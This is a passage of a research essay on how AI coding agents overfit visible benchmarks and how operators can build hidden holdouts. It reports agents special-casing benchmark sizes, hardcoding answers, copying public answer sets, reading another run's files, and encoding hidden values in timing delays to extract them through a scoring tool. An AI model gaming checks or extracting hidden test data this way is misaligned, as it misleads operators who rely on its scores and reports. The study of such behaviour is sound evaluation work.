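Opus improved the wave-equation kernel mainly on the smallest visible grid, where calculation limited the speed. On the held-out grid, both the original and the new kernel reached 97% of the maximum memory speed, which left almost no room for improvement. Gemini's improvement to the number-theoretic transform, a Fourier transform on whole numbers, disappeared for the same reason. The 30% failure rate counts these two cases as failures. If it didn't, the rate would be 14 in 53, or 26%.

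### Why no intent to cheat is needed

The prompts explained how the score worked, but none asked the models to exploit the benchmark. A model trying to raise the score has good reason to speed up the three configurations used to calculate it. Writing a fast path for a common case is also normal practice in performance engineering. Opus openly described its branch as being for the benchmark case.

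The loop then keeps the special case because it raises the score, as in the matrix example, and later rounds build on it. The harness also discouraged small refinements. If three correct candidates in a row came within 15% of the incumbent without beating it, the next prompt included an instruction to try a structurally different approach. Nobody has tested whether this instruction made special cases more common.

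The cryptographic task descriptions required kernels to read their parameters at run time, and the sumcheck description explicitly prohibited fixing them in the code. Opus complied by reading d from its input and then checking whether it was 2. The rule specified where the value had to come from but did not address the problem, which was how much effort went into the code for other values. Even a rule requiring correct results for every value would have allowed a slow general loop, and the harness could not have enforced that rule because it tested only the three visible configurations.

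Gallego concludes that instructions like the one to treat parameters as run-time values do not help, but the experiment shows only that this instruction did not eliminate fingerprinting. Every model working on the cryptographic tasks received it, so one can't tell whether it reduced the number of cases.

### How reliable the counts are

All the runs used one type of chip, Apple's M1 Pro, and each model attempted each task only once. If the 53 wins were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 20% to 44%. But the three models worked on the same tasks, so the wins are not fully independent and the real uncertainty is probably greater.

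Some of the smaller failures may be measurement noise. Neither Opus nor GPT-5.5 found any improvement on the heat-flow simulation, one of the scientific tasks, so both runs ended with the original kernel. Yet Gallego's holdout measurements put these unchanged kernels at 0.86 and 0.82 times the speed of the original. The table's four holdout results for the Ising model and the fluid simulation are all closer to 1 than that. The size checks in the code of GPT-5.5's two kernels are still some evidence of overfitting, but there is little evidence that Opus's two kernels are overfitted.

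The cryptographic measurements are more reliable. The harness repeated them more often, and the visible score varied by less than 1% between repetitions for three of the four kernels that Gallego checked.

Gallego also repeated three of Opus's cryptographic runs, with mixed results:

- A hash-chain kernel that had transferred did so again, with speedups of 17.6 on both the visible benchmark and the holdout.
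- The new sumcheck kernel was 5.3 times as fast on the visible benchmark and ran at 0.89 times the original speed on the holdout, almost exactly as before. This time it had no branch for d = 2. Opus had instead tuned the multiplication for the visible prime, as Gemini did in the original experiment.
- For carry-less multiplication, none of the ten new candidates beat the original kernel, so there was no win that could fail to transfer.

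The particular mechanism depends partly on chance. Gallego infers that the gap itself is a stable property of the task and the selection pressure, but only one of the three repetitions clearly supports this.

A language model, Claude Fable 5, assigned the causes using a fixed list of criteria, and Gallego reviewed its answers. A second model, which did not see those answers, then classified the 16 failures and five runs with code written for a held-out configuration that the task description named. The two models agreed on 15 of these 21 runs. Most disagreements were about borderline cases, such as whether the carry-less multiplication kernel counts as fingerprinting and whether Opus's small losses on the Ising model were noise. The split of the 16 failures into 9, 2, 3 and 2 could easily shift by a few cases.

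Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) report some independent evidence from other hardware in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They used an optimisation loop to write kernels in CUDA, the language for NVIDIA's GPUs, and measured speed on a single input shape. They then timed the finished kernels on other shapes. Kernels for two simple neural-network operations lost performance, while those for a more complex block of layers kept their advantage.

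### The model's prior

A kernel can also suit some sizes better than others before any selection. A model's prior, meaning the knowledge and tendencies it learned in training, may favour settings that are common in published code. Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters for kernels in *Prior Knowledge or Search?*.

The researchers asked two models to write CUDA kernels for three operations, each at ten input sizes. The models had one attempt per kernel and received no timings. Every prompt contained the input size in its example code. Half of the prompts also repeated the size at the end, with an instruction to treat it as the main optimisation target. They generated 20 kernels for each combination of operation and size, at each of three levels of randomness.

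The extra instruction had no measurable effect on how many kernels worked or on the settings they used. The settings also hardly changed with the input size. In one operation, about 80% of the kernels used groups of 256 threads, whatever the size. Every prompt included input sizes, so the experiment doesn't directly measure the effect of providing them. But if the models had used the sizes, the settings should have varied more.

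Redko and colleagues tested whether the models' usual settings were good on all inputs by keeping the algorithm fixed and trying other values by hand. For softmax, which turns lists of numbers into probabilities, 256 threads was the best choice on an input of 256 × 4,096. On an input of 1,024 × 16,384, it was 1.76 times slower than the best choice, 1,024 threads. For large matrix multiplications, the usual tile size was up to 1.68 times slower than the best one. On the smallest inputs, the usual settings were at most 3% slower than the best ones.

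A second experiment compared language models with MetaSchedule, a conventional tuning program. MetaSchedule generates many variants of a kernel, predicts their speed with a small statistical model, runs the most promising ones and updates its predictions. The language models had up to five rounds of feedback. On the standard sizes of KernelBench, a popular set of kernel-writing tasks, the two approaches performed about equally well. When the researchers made the inputs much smaller, MetaSchedule produced the faster kernel in 65% to 71% of cases, depending on the language model.

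This second result does not carry over directly to CUDA, because the language models had to write in the internal format of TVM, a compiler for machine-learning programs. That format is much rarer in public code than CUDA. Feedback seemed to hurt the models in this format, as fewer of their kernels compiled and gave correct results in the fifth round than in the first. But they used the same format at both sets of sizes, so its unfamiliarity alone cannot explain why MetaSchedule outperformed them at the smaller sizes.

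In a third test, which did use CUDA, one of the models, gpt-oss-120b, and Optuna, a general-purpose tuning program, each had 50 attempts to choose settings for 18 fixed kernels. Optuna found the faster settings for 14 of them. For softmax, 84% of the model's thread counts fell in the lowest part of the range, compared with 14% of Optuna's. The model now received timings but still explored only a small part of the possible settings.

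*KernelBenchX* (2026) suggests that a model can learn what efficient kernels look like without learning what makes them fast on particular hardware, because code in training data rarely comes with any record of how fast it runs. This would explain why the same settings recur regardless of input size. The evidence fits this hypothesis, but nobody has tested it by changing the training data.

### How the two explanations fit together

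The two studies' results differ, possibly because their models and setups did. GPT-5.5 wrote a separate Fourier transform for each visible size. It had three sizes to work with, a timing for each one after every round, and a loop that kept whatever was faster. The models that Redko and colleagues tested used much the same settings for every size, but they were smaller, openly available models that had a single attempt and one size to work with.

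A plausible explanation is that the model's prior influences the first version of a kernel, and repeated timing and selection then tune it towards the visible configurations. Consistent with this, Lange and colleagues found that adding input shapes to the prompt sometimes led to faster kernels in their loop, which did provide timings. Confirming the explanation would require giving the same model the same sizes with and without timings, which none of these studies did.

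A special case for the visible sizes produces a gap between visible and held-out results, but a habit may not. If a model uses 256 threads out of habit, the original kernel may well do the same. Both kernels then slow down by the same factor on a large held-out input, so the improvement appears to transfer completely. A gap of 1 therefore doesn't mean that the kernel suits the held-out size.

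## Building a holdout that tests transfer

A holdout can only reveal failures on the kinds of input it contains, so designing one starts with what the finished code is for.

### Step 1: State what the code must work on

Whoever builds the holdout should write down which inputs the program has to handle, how common each kind is, and what should happen on all others. For the matrix routine, they might specify square matrices from n = 100 to n = 2,000, with all sizes equally common, and require the routine to be correct and no slower than the starting program on every input.

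Sometimes the goal is to specialise code to a known workload. In *Distribution-Aware Programming* (Koganti, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent wrote solvers for 21 artificial workloads. Each was a hard optimisation problem, such as colouring a graph or finding a short round trip through a set of cities, with a hidden pattern in the inputs. The agent saw 64 training and 32 validation instances of each, but not the rule that generated them. It guessed at a pattern, wrote a program to measure it in the training instances, and then wrote a solver that relied on it. After several rounds, the researchers took the solver with the best validation results and tested it on 500 new instances from the same workload.

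On these holdouts the solvers reached a mean quality of 0.971, where 1 is optimal. They were about 529 times as fast as a good conventional heuristic, 345 times as fast as the commercial package Gurobi, and 17 times as fast as exact methods with a time limit. Choosing the best existing method for each problem gave slightly better solutions (0.981) but took 43 times as long.

The conference version, *LLM Agents for Distribution-Aware Algorithmic Discovery*, includes a theorem about when such solvers generalise. Take a library of solvers that existed before anyone drew the sample, discard every solver that fails on any of m sample instances, and keep the fastest of the rest. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new instances from the same distribution is at most

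(L + ln(2/δ)) / m

where L is the length of the solver's description. In a library of 1,000 equally weighted solvers, L is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. With 64 instances and δ = 0.05, the limit is 17%. A similar bound keeps the running time close to that of the best correct solver in the library.

The theorem is of little use for code written from scratch, which is in effect chosen from an enormous library. For a program of 1,000 bytes, L is about 5,500 and the limit is far above 100%. The evidence that these solvers generalise comes instead from their performance on the 500 held-out instances.

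That evidence covers only the same workload. Galanti (2026), also titled *Distribution-Aware Programming*, describes a solver for one of the colouring workloads that returns a stored colouring after checking it for conflicts and repairing any it finds. This would be blatant overfitting on a general benchmark, but in this workload the vertices keep the same roles from one instance to the next. Galanti also warns that relabelling the inputs can change the quality on some workloads. Renumbering the vertices doesn't change a graph's structure but could make a stored colouring useless, so the workload description should specify whether the numbering is stable.

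The approach also worked on inputs from outside the study. The agent used the public instances of PACE 2025, an algorithm competition, to write a solver that gave valid answers on all 100 private instances of one problem, in 2.9 seconds on average. The competition's own solvers found answers about 3% better but took 75 to 125 times as long.

A holdout for code meant to handle a whole class of problems needs more than fresh instances of one workload. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026) reports that algorithms a model wrote for inventory control and for choosing which products to offer kept performing well on new instances outside the original benchmarks.

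### Step 2: Choose what varies

Each kind of change exposes different faults. The table uses the matrix routine as an example.

| What changes | Example | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh draws only | New random entries, same three sizes | Stored answers, gains due to chance | Special cases for the visible sizes |
| Size | n = 1,000 | Branches on size, settings that suit only some sizes | Reliance on a parameter or data pattern that stays the same |
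| Parameter | Single instead of double precision | Branches on that parameter, errors in code that never ran | Faults tied to size or data |
| Data distribution | Mostly zeros | Algorithms that rely on typical data | Special cases for sizes or parameters |
| Several at once | n = 1,000, single precision, mostly zeros | Faults that appear only in combination | Which change caused a failure |

A holdout needs, at a minimum, freshly drawn inputs. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari et al., 2026) describes a set of 722 kernels for testing AI agents that speed up code. In a test that deliberately kept the inputs fixed, one agent's program for adding up an array appeared to run 5,309 times as fast as the baseline, because it had stored its result and returned it whenever it recognised the input. On new inputs, it ran 20 times as fast as the baseline.

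But freshly drawn inputs differ only in the ways the input generator allows. In another HPCAgent-Bench task, a program must find the first number in an array that exceeds a threshold. The original generator always put the only such number between 40% and 70% of the way through, and the agents could read the generator's code. Twelve of 36 final programs searched that stretch first and looked elsewhere only if they found nothing. This worked on every input the generator could produce but gave the wrong answer whenever there was an earlier match. Budanaz and colleagues then wrote a generator that adds an earlier match to every input. With it, the benchmark rejected 35 of 84 programs for this task, 33 of them because of that match.

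Combined changes can reach boundary cases that single changes miss. Gallego's visible benchmark for Merkle trees, which summarise data by repeatedly hashing small groups, used groups of two and a power of two as the number of items. The holdout used groups of four and 2^19 items. Since 2^19 is not a power of four, the last group is incomplete and the kernel has to pad it. But a failure could come from the group size, the padding or both. If extra tests are easy to run, it is better to have a holdout for each change as well as a combined one, which also makes it easier to separate the causes of a gap later.

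If the code will run on several machines, hardware belongs on the list too. Budanaz and colleagues moved kernels from an AMD machine to an NVIDIA one. They first set aside programs with device-specific code, which made up as much as 29% of the programs in one language. Of the remaining 1,104 programs, 1,076 still gave correct results.

### Step 3: Avoid values that a model can guess

A model can easily anticipate a holdout if the held-out parameter has only a few plausible values. One of Gallego's tasks computes chains of hashes, with 16-byte hashes in the visible benchmark and 32-byte hashes in the holdout. In a run where the task description did not mention the held-out width, GPT-5.5 still wrote code for 32-byte hashes, a standard width in the SPHINCS+ signature scheme. It tuned its code for every width it covered, so the code ran 20.8 times as fast as the original on the holdout. But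 this result does not show how the code would perform at widths the model had not anticipated.

Sizes offer far more choice. GPT-5.5's branches in the fluid and magnetism simulations missed the held-out widths of 192 and 1,536 because they covered only powers of two. The held-out length of 256 for the 3D Fourier transform was a riskier choice, because it is the obvious next guess after the visible lengths of 32, 64 and 128. It exposed the slow general code only because GPT-5.5 had not written a fourth routine.

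Gallego proves that recognising exact values gains almost nothing when no single value is likely. Suppose a program differs from a reference program on at most L configurations that it recognises by value, and by no more than σ on each. Let μ be the probability of the most likely configuration. On a benchmark of N randomly drawn configurations, the program's score exceeds its true average by an expected amount of at most

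2σL × √(μ/N)

If sizes come from 100,000 equally likely values, a program with 128 special cases gains at most 0.018σ on a benchmark of 2,048 configurations. If there are only 128 possible values, the program can have a special case for each one, and a simulated attack gains about 0.14σ.

The proof works only if the program's special values are fixed before anyone draws the configurations. It therefore applies to a holdout that the operator draws after the program is finished, but not to a visible benchmark whose sizes the model can read and write branches for. If the operator draws the held-out matrix size uniformly from the whole numbers 100 to 2,000, a model that writes special cases for ten sizes in that range has about a 0.5% chance of including the held-out size.

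Programs can also branch on ranges, such as n > 1,500, which the proof does not cover. In a simulation with 25,600 equally likely values, an attack that grouped values into ranges inflated the score more than 40 times as much as one that targeted single values. Testing at an unusual size also does not reveal an algorithm that depends on evenly distributed data. A holdout therefore needs sizes from across the whole range and at least one change in the data.

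### Step 4: Measure speed as well as correctness

All nine kernels that Gallego classified as fingerprinting gave correct results on the holdout, but eight ran slower there than the starting program. A holdout that checked only the answers would have caught just two of the 16 failures.

It is worth timing the starting program on the same held-out inputs and the same machine before the optimisation begins. If the starting program is already close to the hardware's limit on an input, as on Gallego's holdout for the wave equation, an input of a different size will be more informative.

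The correctness check also needs testing. When Budanaz and colleagues audited tasks they had adopted from older benchmarks, they found 18 in which a program could pass while ignoring its input. They changed the inputs and now test every new task for this fault.

Checks on decimal calculations also need a tolerance, because adding the same numbers in a different order changes the rounding. HPCAgent-Bench lets the tolerance grow with the square root of the number of terms in a sum, which is roughly how rounding errors accumulate. To test whether this tolerance would let wrong answers through, HPCAgent-Bench corrupted correct outputs in 17 ways. For the scientific kernels, the check accepted up to 7.0% of the corrupted outputs. Adding a limit on the total error across the output cut this to at most 3.2%.

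### Step 5: Choose the number of cases and repeats

For one finished program with scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of held-out cases needed to keep the measured score from exceeding the true average by more than r, except with probability β:

N = ln(1/β) / (2r²)

With β = 0.05, a holdout needs 150 cases for a margin of 0.1 and 600 for a margin of 0.05. After ten rounds of one-bit feedback, a visible benchmark needs about 530 cases for the 0.1 margin. The holdout figures apply only if the operator draws the cases at random and has not used them to choose the program. A single held-out configuration, as in Gallego's study, can reveal a failure but can't show how common failures are across the workload.

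Timings need to be repeated because they vary between runs. Gallego's harness ran each kernel three times to warm up, took the median of ten timed runs, and repeated the whole procedure three times. Even so, one of the four kernels checked was unstable. Its score varied by about 10%, and it took no more than about a millisecond per run. All configurations that took at least 5 milliseconds had noise below 5%, so inputs that take longer to run are preferable where the workload allows them. Budanaz and colleagues timed each program five times on each of four inputs and applied a Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the running times. They recorded a speedup of 1 when the test did not confirm a difference on an input, which happened for 215 of 8,764 timed inputs.

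Even with precise timing, optimisation results vary by chance from run to run. Budanaz and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B the same text-search task 20 times, and the resulting programs ran at between 0.51 and almost 100 times the baseline speed. Any comparison of two prompts, such as one that mentions a holdout and one that does not, has to allow for this variation.

Suppose each of n tasks runs once with each prompt, and s is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the speedup between identical runs. Budanaz and colleagues calculate the smallest ratio R between the two average speedups that a test at the 5% level would detect with 80% probability:

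R = exp(2.8 × √2 × s / √n)

Solving for n, the number of tasks, gives n = 2 × (2.8s / ln R)². They estimated s at 0.41 for OSS-120B and 1.09 for Qwen3.8-27B. To detect a 20% difference with OSS-120B, R is 1.2 and n = 2 × (2.8 × 0.41 / ln 1.2)² ≈ 79.3, so the comparison needs 80 tasks.

| Ratio to detect | Tasks needed, s = 0.41 | Tasks needed, s = 1.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 80 | 561 |
| 1.5 | 17 | 114 |
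| 2.0 | 6 | 39 |

These values of s come from only four kernels, so a short pilot on one's own tasks would give a better estimate. The formula also relies on a normal approximation, which makes its results optimistic when the number of tasks is small. Running each task several times reduces the number of tasks required, but it helps less when the prompt's effect varies more between tasks.

Comparing failure rates also takes many runs. If 30% of wins fail to transfer with one prompt and 15% with the other, detecting the difference takes about 118 wins per prompt, by the standard formula for two proportions. If wins are as frequent as in Gallego's experiment, that would take about 145 runs per prompt.

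### Step 6: Keep the holdout out of reach

The holdout needs to be stored where the model cannot read it, because an instruction not to look at it is not enough. In HPCAgent-Bench, each agent works in a container that holds its own files, the kernel and the instructions. A separate program, the judge, generates the test inputs from two secret random seeds, one for a scoring tool that the agent may call while it works and the other for the final grade. The two sets of inputs do not overlap, and an automatic check confirms that the container holds neither seed. Budanaz and colleagues recommend allowing unlimited calls to the scoring tool but only one final submission.

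The second seed proved useful when an agent tried to extract hidden values through the scoring tool. The best algorithm depended on a number the agent could not see, and the tool returned only a speedup. The agent submitted code that paused for a time calculated from the hidden number and the input size, so that it could work out both from the reported speedup. This gained it nothing, because the final grade used different inputs. Its final program was about as fast as the baseline.

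Secret seeds do not help if the generator is predictable, as with the match that always fell in the same stretch of the array. The generator for the final inputs should therefore be inaccessible too. A holdout can also leak through prompts, as happened in some of Gallego's task descriptions. An automatic search of every prompt for the held-out values would have caught this.

HPCAgent-Bench also flags speedups that the hardware could not deliver, and code that pauses, reads a clock, opens files or loads other code while running. Of 10,633 graded submissions, the checks flagged 54 for manual inspection. Two of these were supposed to run on the CPU but had loaded code for the GPU. Programs can overfit without these tricks, as the ones that searched the likely stretch of the array first did, so 54 is not a count of overfitted programs.

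## Telling the model that a holdout exists

Once a holdout is ready, the operator has to decide whether to mention it to the model. A sentence such as "we will also test the finished program on other inputs" is easy to add and reveals no answers. It might make the model less likely to write special cases for the visible benchmark, or more careful with code that the benchmark never runs.

However, the message affects only which candidates the model writes, not which ones the harness keeps. Suppose 30% of candidates contain a special case good enough to win, and the message cuts this to 10%. If candidates are independent, the chance that at least one of these appears within ten rounds falls from 97% to 65%. Over 30 rounds it is still 96%, so a long loop can undo most of the benefit. The message also doesn't stop the harness from keeping candidates that score well because of noise.

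### Two studies on Quran recitation

The most direct evidence comes from *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026). The researchers needed a program for an app that checks how well people have memorised the Quran. Given an error-prone speech-recognition transcript, the program has to identify the verses and divide the transcript between them, or reject the recording if it is not a recitation. The score is the sum of the error rates for these three tasks, so lower is better, and a program that rejects everything scores 2.

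Two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5), each wrote the program from scratch three times. They worked for up to 30 rounds or one hour in a loop that kept a change only if the score improved.

Study 1 had no holdout. All 258 recordings counted towards the score, and when a program got one wrong, the agent saw the correct verses in the failure report. Codex reached an average error of 0.0071, compared with 0.0783 for Claude, although all six runs had arrived at much the same algorithm. After 13 rounds, by which point every Claude run had stopped, Codex's error was 0.026 to 0.044, only modestly better than Claude's final 0.062 to 0.088. Codex then reduced its error largely by hard-coding answers for individual recordings, and one of its programs mapped a single garbled transcript directly to the right verse.

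The researchers measured hardcoding by counting the six-digit verse numbers in the finished code. The count may include a few legitimate constants. Codex's three programs contained 39, 19 and 41, and Claude's contained none. The instructions did not prohibit hardcoding.

For Study 2, the researchers changed four things:

- They set aside 107 of the recordings as a holdout and left 151 for the loop.
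- They removed the correct verses from the failure reports.
- They told both agents that a holdout existed and that memorising the visible recordings would not transfer to it.
- They gave each run a fresh copy of the files, because in an earlier attempt Codex had read another run's unfinished solution through the shared version history.

This time, Codex's programs contained no hardcoded verse numbers. The table shows the errors for each run. The last column excludes the part of the score given for rejecting recordings that are not recitations.

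| Run | Rounds | Visible error | Holdout error | Holdout error without rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | 12 | 0.0441 | 0.0796 | 0.0796 |
| Claude 2 | 7 | 0.0982 | 0.1534 | 0.1534 |
| Claude 3 | 8 | 0.0661 | 0.1306 | 0.1306 |
| Codex 1 | 20 | 0.0075 | 0.0869 | 0.0869 |
| Codex 2 | 8 | 0.0451 | 0.5882 | 0.0882 |
| Codex 3 | 22 | 0.0082 | 0.0793 | 0.0793 |

### What stopped the hardcoding

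Askarbekuly and colleagues write in their conclusion that memorisation vanished "with one paragraph of disclosure". But in their analysis they credit the four changes together and say that disclosure alone should account for less than the whole effect.

The caution is justified because withholding the correct verses might have been enough on its own to reduce overfitting. Codex's late special cases in Study 1 relied on the answers in the failure reports, and Study 2 withheld those answers.

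The researchers also argue that the holdout itself made memorisation useless, but that was true only for the holdout score, which the agents never saw. The loop still scored programs on the visible recordings, so hardcoding answers to those would have raised a program's score. A holdout that the agents did not know about could have affected them only by shrinking the visible set. The fresh copies are also an unlikely explanation, since Codex took its answers from the failure reports, not from other runs. The main remaining explanations are disclosing the holdout and withholding the answers, and the study cannot separate their effects.

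The disclosure paragraph also told the agent that memorised answers would not transfer. This is close to telling it not to memorise them, and might reduce overfitting without any mention of a holdout.

The sample is also small. If the changes had no effect, a split as clean as three out of three runs against none would still arise by chance one time in ten. Claude's runs add no evidence on hardcoding because it hardcoded no answers even in Study 1. A collaborator later ran two other agents, Cursor and Antigravity, with the Study 2 harness. They didn't hardcode answers either, but nobody had tested them under Study 1's conditions.

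### The gap that remained

Study 1 had no holdout score, so it is unknown whether the disclosure narrowed the gap. Running Study 1's programs on the new holdout would not produce one, because the 107 recordings in that holdout were part of Study 1's visible benchmark.

Study 2 does show that a gap can persist without hardcoding. The gap is the holdout error minus the visible error, since lower scores are better here. It averaged 0.231 for Codex and 0.052 for Claude. Before the runs, the researchers predicted that Codex would have a much larger gap, and they count this result as confirmation.

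But most of Codex's gap comes from one recording. The holdout contains only two recordings that are not recitations, so a program that wrongly accepts one of them loses 0.5. Codex did this in its second run. Without the rejection part of the score, its average gap falls to 0.065, only slightly larger than Claude's 0.052. (The visible scores need no such correction, because a rejection error there would also have cost 0.5, and all six are far below that.)

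In relative terms, Codex overfit more. With rejection left out, its holdout error was about four times its visible error, while Claude's was 1.7 times. But Codex's programs were still better on the holdout, with an average error of 0.085 against Claude's 0.121. Choosing the agent with the smaller gap would therefore have meant getting the worse program for identifying and dividing verses.

Codex's later rounds seem to have had little effect on holdout error. Its second run stopped after eight rounds with a visible error of 0.045, while the other two continued until theirs was about 0.008. Without rejection, all three runs had nearly the same holdout error.

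The true gaps may be somewhat larger than these figures. Cursor's programs, which went through only five to nine rounds, did better on the holdout than on the visible recordings in all three runs, possibly because the holdout is slightly easier. An easier holdout would hide some of the other agents' overfitting.

The app now uses the program with the lowest holdout error in place of a system that people had refined by hand over months. Askarbekuly and colleagues describe the new program as about ten times better, with an error of 0.079 against 0.760, but most of the old system's error came from accepting one of the two non-recitations. Without that mistake, its error was about 0.26, roughly three times that of the new program.

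### Models that knew about a hidden test

In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of telling the model that a holdout exists, although that was not their aim. Their benchmark, AgentPressureBench, consists of 34 machine-learning tasks adapted from Kaggle competitions. In each task, an agent improves a program that trains a model and makes predictions. The agent's files include a public evaluation set with the correct answers. After each of up to 30 rounds, a simulated user reports the public score and demands a better one.

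The initial prompt for every task told the agent that a hidden evaluator would also score a private set, and that the agent would not see the result. Even so, agents exploited the public answers in 403 of 1,326 runs, or 30%. (The paper's conclusion gives 462, but its abstract and results give 403.) Most of the exploiting programs copied the answers into their predictions or trained on them, which is closer to using leaked answers than to overfitting.

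GPT-5.4 exploited the public answers in 97% of its runs, while Llama 3.3 70B never did. Models that did better on the private data generally exploited the public answers more often.

Every prompt mentioned the private set, so these runs can't show whether the sentence reduced exploitation, only that it was far from enough to prevent it. A preliminary experiment allows a rough comparison because its prompts did not mention the private data. On its single task, predicting income from census data, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each exploited the answers in all five runs, reaching 100% accuracy on the public data and about 81% on the private data. GPT-5.4 therefore exploited the answers in almost every run with or without the sentence, although the tasks and the set-up differed.

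The user's repeated requests seem to have mattered more than the mention of a private set. Chen and colleagues varied the tone of the messages in 12 runs per setting. With mild requests for improvement, 25% of runs exploited the answers by the fifth round. With the default messages, full of exclamation marks and demands for a clear jump in the score, 75% did, but with openly abusive messages, only 42% did. The sentence about the private set was in the prompt throughout, but it appeared only once, at the start, and every later message was about the public score.

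Gallego published the instructions and the feedback format shared by all the cryptographic tasks, and neither mentions a holdout. The failure rate in the kernel experiment described earlier therefore doesn't show whether a general warning would have helped.

### Forbidding the shortcut

An operator can also tell the model directly what not to do. Chen and colleagues compared three prompts on three tasks with four models, running each combination once.

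| Prompt | Runs that exploited the public answers |
|---|---|
| Default, which mentions the hidden private set | 12 of 12 |
| Default, but calls the public data a held-out test set, not for training or tuning | 9 of 12 |
| Default, plus a ban on using the public answers for training, tuning or prediction | 1 of 12 |

The drop from 100% to 8.3% is much too large to be due to chance, but with 12 runs the 95% confidence interval for the lower figure is 0.2% to 38%. The difference between 12 and 9 is weak evidence that one prompt works better than the other, because a difference at least that large would occur about a fifth of the time if they worked equally well.

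In one of the nine runs, Claude Opus 4.6 had to locate characters in images of old Japanese texts. It reread the prompt, decided that it should not train on the answers, and then copied them into its predictions. The explicit ban ruled out this interpretation. However, the ban was accompanied by an instruction to make improvements that should generalise to the hidden private set, so the experiment does not show what the ban would have achieved alone.

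*ImpossibleBench* (2025) reports a similarly large effect. The benchmark changes the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the task descriptions. A program can pass these tests only by violating the description, for instance by recognising a test and returning the wrong answer it expects, so the pass rate measures how often the model cheats.

One experiment compared four prompts of increasing strictness on short programming problems. The loosest asked the model to follow the description and pass all the tests. The strictest told it to stop and explain if any test was inconsistent with the description, and not to shape the code to pass the tests. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1%. OpenAI's o3 also cheated more than 85% of the time under the looser prompts, but its rate fell only to 33% under the strictest. The prompt did not significantly affect results on the original,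 solvable problems.

*ImpossibleBench* also reports that the effect was much smaller when the task was to fix bugs in real software projects. Using a strict prompt instead of a loose one reduced GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. A strong result on short problems may therefore not carry over to larger programs.

The strictest prompt also allowed the model to stop and report the faulty test instead of cheating. An optimisation loop normally requires another candidate every round, so a model that has run out of general improvements has no such option. An operator could provide one by letting the model end the run early.

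None of the four prompts mentions a holdout. Together with the AgentPressureBench results, they suggest that a model responds more reliably to a description of the unwanted behaviour than to being told that someone will test for it later.

### Why less cheating need not mean a smaller gap

Most of these experiments measured how often models cheated, not the size of the gap. The gap can also close without the program improving. If a message only stopped the model from writing special cases in the matrix routine, the visible speedup would fall from 5 to 2 and the gap from 2.5 to 1, but the routine would be no faster at n = 1,000.

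In one such case, described by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to write a program that converts written Russian, including numbers and dates, into the words a person would say. With the default prompt, its program copied the public answers and scored 1.00 on the public data and 0.97 on the private data. With the ban, it scored 0.97 on both. The ban made the public score accurate, which is valuable in itself, but did not raise the private score. Chen and colleagues give both scores with and without the ban only for this example, so it is unclear how often a ban leads to better programs.

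Telling the model that a holdout exists might sometimes reduce overfitting. On the task with the old Japanese texts, the default program scored 1.00 on the public data and 0.00 on the private data, because it converted the answers in the file instead of finding the characters. A model that could not use the answers would have had to at least try to find the characters.

A large gap can also occur with little or no cheating. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large projects, from a parser for a data format to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check each feature separately, while the held-out tests combine features. For a database, the agent might see one test for joining tables and another for grouping rows, and the holdout would require a query that does both. The agents could already read in the specification that people would use the features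 in combination.

Every model scored nearly full marks on the visible tests, but scores on the held-out tests were often much lower. Claude Code's gap averaged roughly 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on the search strategy. The worst gaps grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. Some programs cheated, including a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs. Others implemented each feature separately, so the features could not share data.

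Zhao and colleagues seem to go too far in calling the whole gap "reward hacking", meaning that the agent pursues the score at the expense of what the user wants. An agent may write a program whose parts do not fit together while honestly trying to do the task, and the finding that weaker models had larger gaps fits a lack of skill at least as well as an attempt to game the tests. Telling such a model about a holdout might prompt it to test combinations of features but would not give it the ability to make them work.

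*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents difficult programming problems and full access to the visible tests, but held back up to ten of the original tests for each problem without telling the agents. On 145 problems with sound tests, Codex (running GPT-5) hardcoded answers in 0.7% of cases and Claude Code (running Sonnet 4) in 2.1%. On nine problems whose tests were faulty or rejected valid answers, the rates were 44% and 33%. Agents therefore hardcoded so rarely when an honest solution could pass that telling them about the holdout could have reduced it only slightly.

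In the same experiment, three of Claude's programs cheated without producing a gap, passing all the visible and held-out tests with a shortcut that did not solve the problem in general. Four legitimate attempts, two by Claude and one each by Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, did produce a gap. They passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one, for instance because they missed an unusual case or ran too slowly.

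### Differences between current models

Newer models have replaced most of those in these experiments, and current models differ so much in how often they cheat that telling them about a holdout may be unnecessary for some and insufficient for others. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates across 25 scenarios in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were both at 4.1%. At the high end, Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

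These rates depend heavily on the test. The Center for AI Safety's benchmark, CheatBench, includes shortcuts such as finding a hidden answer key or copying somebody else's work. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that the lowest rate was 11%, for Opus 5.5, and the next lowest was 39%, for Muse Spark 1.3. Any OpenAI model on that list must therefore have scored at least 39%, although four OpenAI models lead Gray Swan's ranking. The two rankings may cover different versions, as GPT-6.2 Astra came out only in November.

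Mantas Mazeika, one of the researchers behind CheatBench, told IT Brew that plain instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes limit cheating. Neither benchmark measures how well optimised code performs on a holdout, so a low cheating rate does not guarantee a small gap between visible and holdout scores. To find out whether a message helps, an operator has to test it with the model that will do the work.

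### An experiment that varies only the disclosure

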